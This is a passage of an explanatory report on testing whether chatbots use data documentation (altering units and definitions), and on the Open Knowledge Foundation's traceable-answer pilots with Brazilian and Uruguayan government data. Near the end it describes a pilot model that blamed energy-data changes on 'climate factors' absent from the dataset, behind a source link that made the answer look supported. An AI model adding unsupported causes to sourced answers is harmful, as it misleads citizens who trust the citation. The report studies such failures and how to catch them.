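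Khan and Bhuyan show how misleading the result can be without the unaltered runs. In one version of their test, they added the copied words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. On the NQ questions, the model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer in 58 of 69 cases, which would look like a strong effect on its own. Without the added words, it cited the passage in all 69, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. In their main version, they could work out in advance that the unaltered rate would be zero, because their setting made the model repeat its output exactly. People who test commercial chatbots often can't rely on exact repetition.

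Ye used a similar method in the test with emptied definitions. So did Mohammadi and colleagues, who found that coding agents followed a bad written standard as readily as a good one. In both experiments, the text affected what the models did. Changing a single field gives a more precise result, because the tester can calculate the number the model should report.

The test has several limits:

- An unchanged answer doesn't always mean that the model ignored the field. The column's name might also contain the unit, or the server might convert the numbers before it sends them. The model may also have sensibly rejected the change. If a false unit implied that a small country had 40 billion workers, a good model would question it. The test works best with unfamiliar data for which both versions are plausible.
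- The answer has to depend on the field. The third district's share of employment is 933 / 2,000, or about 47%, whether the numbers are persons or thousands.
- A changed answer shows that the model used this field for this question. The model may still choose the wrong survey weight.
- The new runs are not the original one. They show how the model tends to behave, but the model could have made an isolated mistake in the answer that a user received.
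- The test can't reveal an error in the original documentation. A model that faithfully applies a wrong unit will pass.

Agencies and developers can run the test, but ordinary users can't, because they can't edit the documentation that a chatbot receives. Testing 12 fields with 20 runs each, plus 20 runs with no change, takes only 260 runs. Agencies and developers would have to keep the altered documentation away from real users, because it would cause errors in the answers those users get.

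### The Open Knowledge Foundation's traceable answers

In 2026, the Open Knowledge Foundation worked with Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General and Uruguay's digital government agency, AGESIC, to build a system meant to let people trace a chatbot's answers back to official data. *MCP for open data portals trust depends on understanding the data* (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2026) reports that the Brazilian pilot used data on parliamentary amendments, which are changes that members of congress make to the budget. The Uruguayan pilot used the National Energy Balance, which covers energy imports, generation and capacity.

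The foundation started from the view that nobody should trust a language model for facts. It put the accuracy of database queries written by commercial models at about 50%, which is lower than more recent tests have found. In its design, people write the tools that retrieve the data, and the model only chooses a tool and presents the result.

The project's code, described in Open Knowledge Foundation's *mcp-ckan*, separates what the model reads from what the user sees. Each tool returns a text for the model and a structured record for the chat window. The record has these fields:

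| Field | What it holds | Required in the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Information that points to the original data | Yes |
| Table | Rows of data for display | No |
| Charts | Data for drawing charts | No |
| Force | A message that the user sees exactly as written | No |

The tool supplies the link to the source, so the model can't attach it afterwards to a passage with similar words, which was the problem in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment. A citizen who asks about Uruguay's energy imports can follow the link to the official dataset and look for the number there. If the tool also returns a table, she can check the answer against it in the chat.

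However, the link is only as reliable as the tool. In the early version of the code, the server refuses to load a tool that doesn't declare the standard output format, but it doesn't check what the tool later returns. One example in the instructions states a country's GDP as $1.2 trillion and gives a web address on a separate line. The program doesn't check that the file at that address contains the number.

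The record also has no separate fields for the filters, the unit or the definition. Without these details, a citizen could find the right number in the right file and still not know whether "import" includes energy that only passes through Uruguay or is later re-exported, or whether the figures are provisional or final. The foundation itself raised both questions about the Uruguayan data.

The most revealing failure in the pilots came when the system attributed changes in Uruguay's energy data partly to "climate factors", although the dataset had no climate data. A link to that dataset would have made the whole answer look well supported. People who knew the data had to review answers during development to find such problems. They tested the system with questions that citizens often ask and rewrote the tool descriptions where the model had misinterpreted something. Writing and refining the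 descriptions took longer than the programming.

The project's field guide, published in September, sets out six steps for tracing answers to source records and recommends separating facts from interpretation and checking arithmetic (Open Knowledge Foundation, *New Field Guide*, 2026). Both recommendations fit the failures the foundation had already described. The guide also discusses the experiment's limits, including a "blank chat" problem, presumably that an empty chat box doesn't show people which questions the data can answer.

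The Open Knowledge Foundation promises that every reply from *Open Data Chat*, its public prototype with data on international aid, is "accurate, transparent and verifiable" and never comes from the AI's own knowledge. The design can't fully guarantee this. The tools control which data the model receives, but the model still writes the reply and could add a cause that the data don't support.

*Traceable AI Answers for Public Data* (Thaimai, 2026) reports that audience members at the project's closing event asked how governments should log the system's activity. Gustavo Suarez of AGESIC worried about the cost of running the models. The foundation now plans to propose a standard format for citations across AI tools. In June it also planned to study when traceability builds trust and when it gets in the user's way, but its later posts about the project include no results on how many people open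 the sources or find errors in them.

A standard citation would help an auditor more if it included the filters, unit and definition along with the link. The existing "force" field could display some of this. For example, a tool for energy imports could use it to print the figure with a fixed sentence about whether re-exports count, and the model could not omit or change that sentence.
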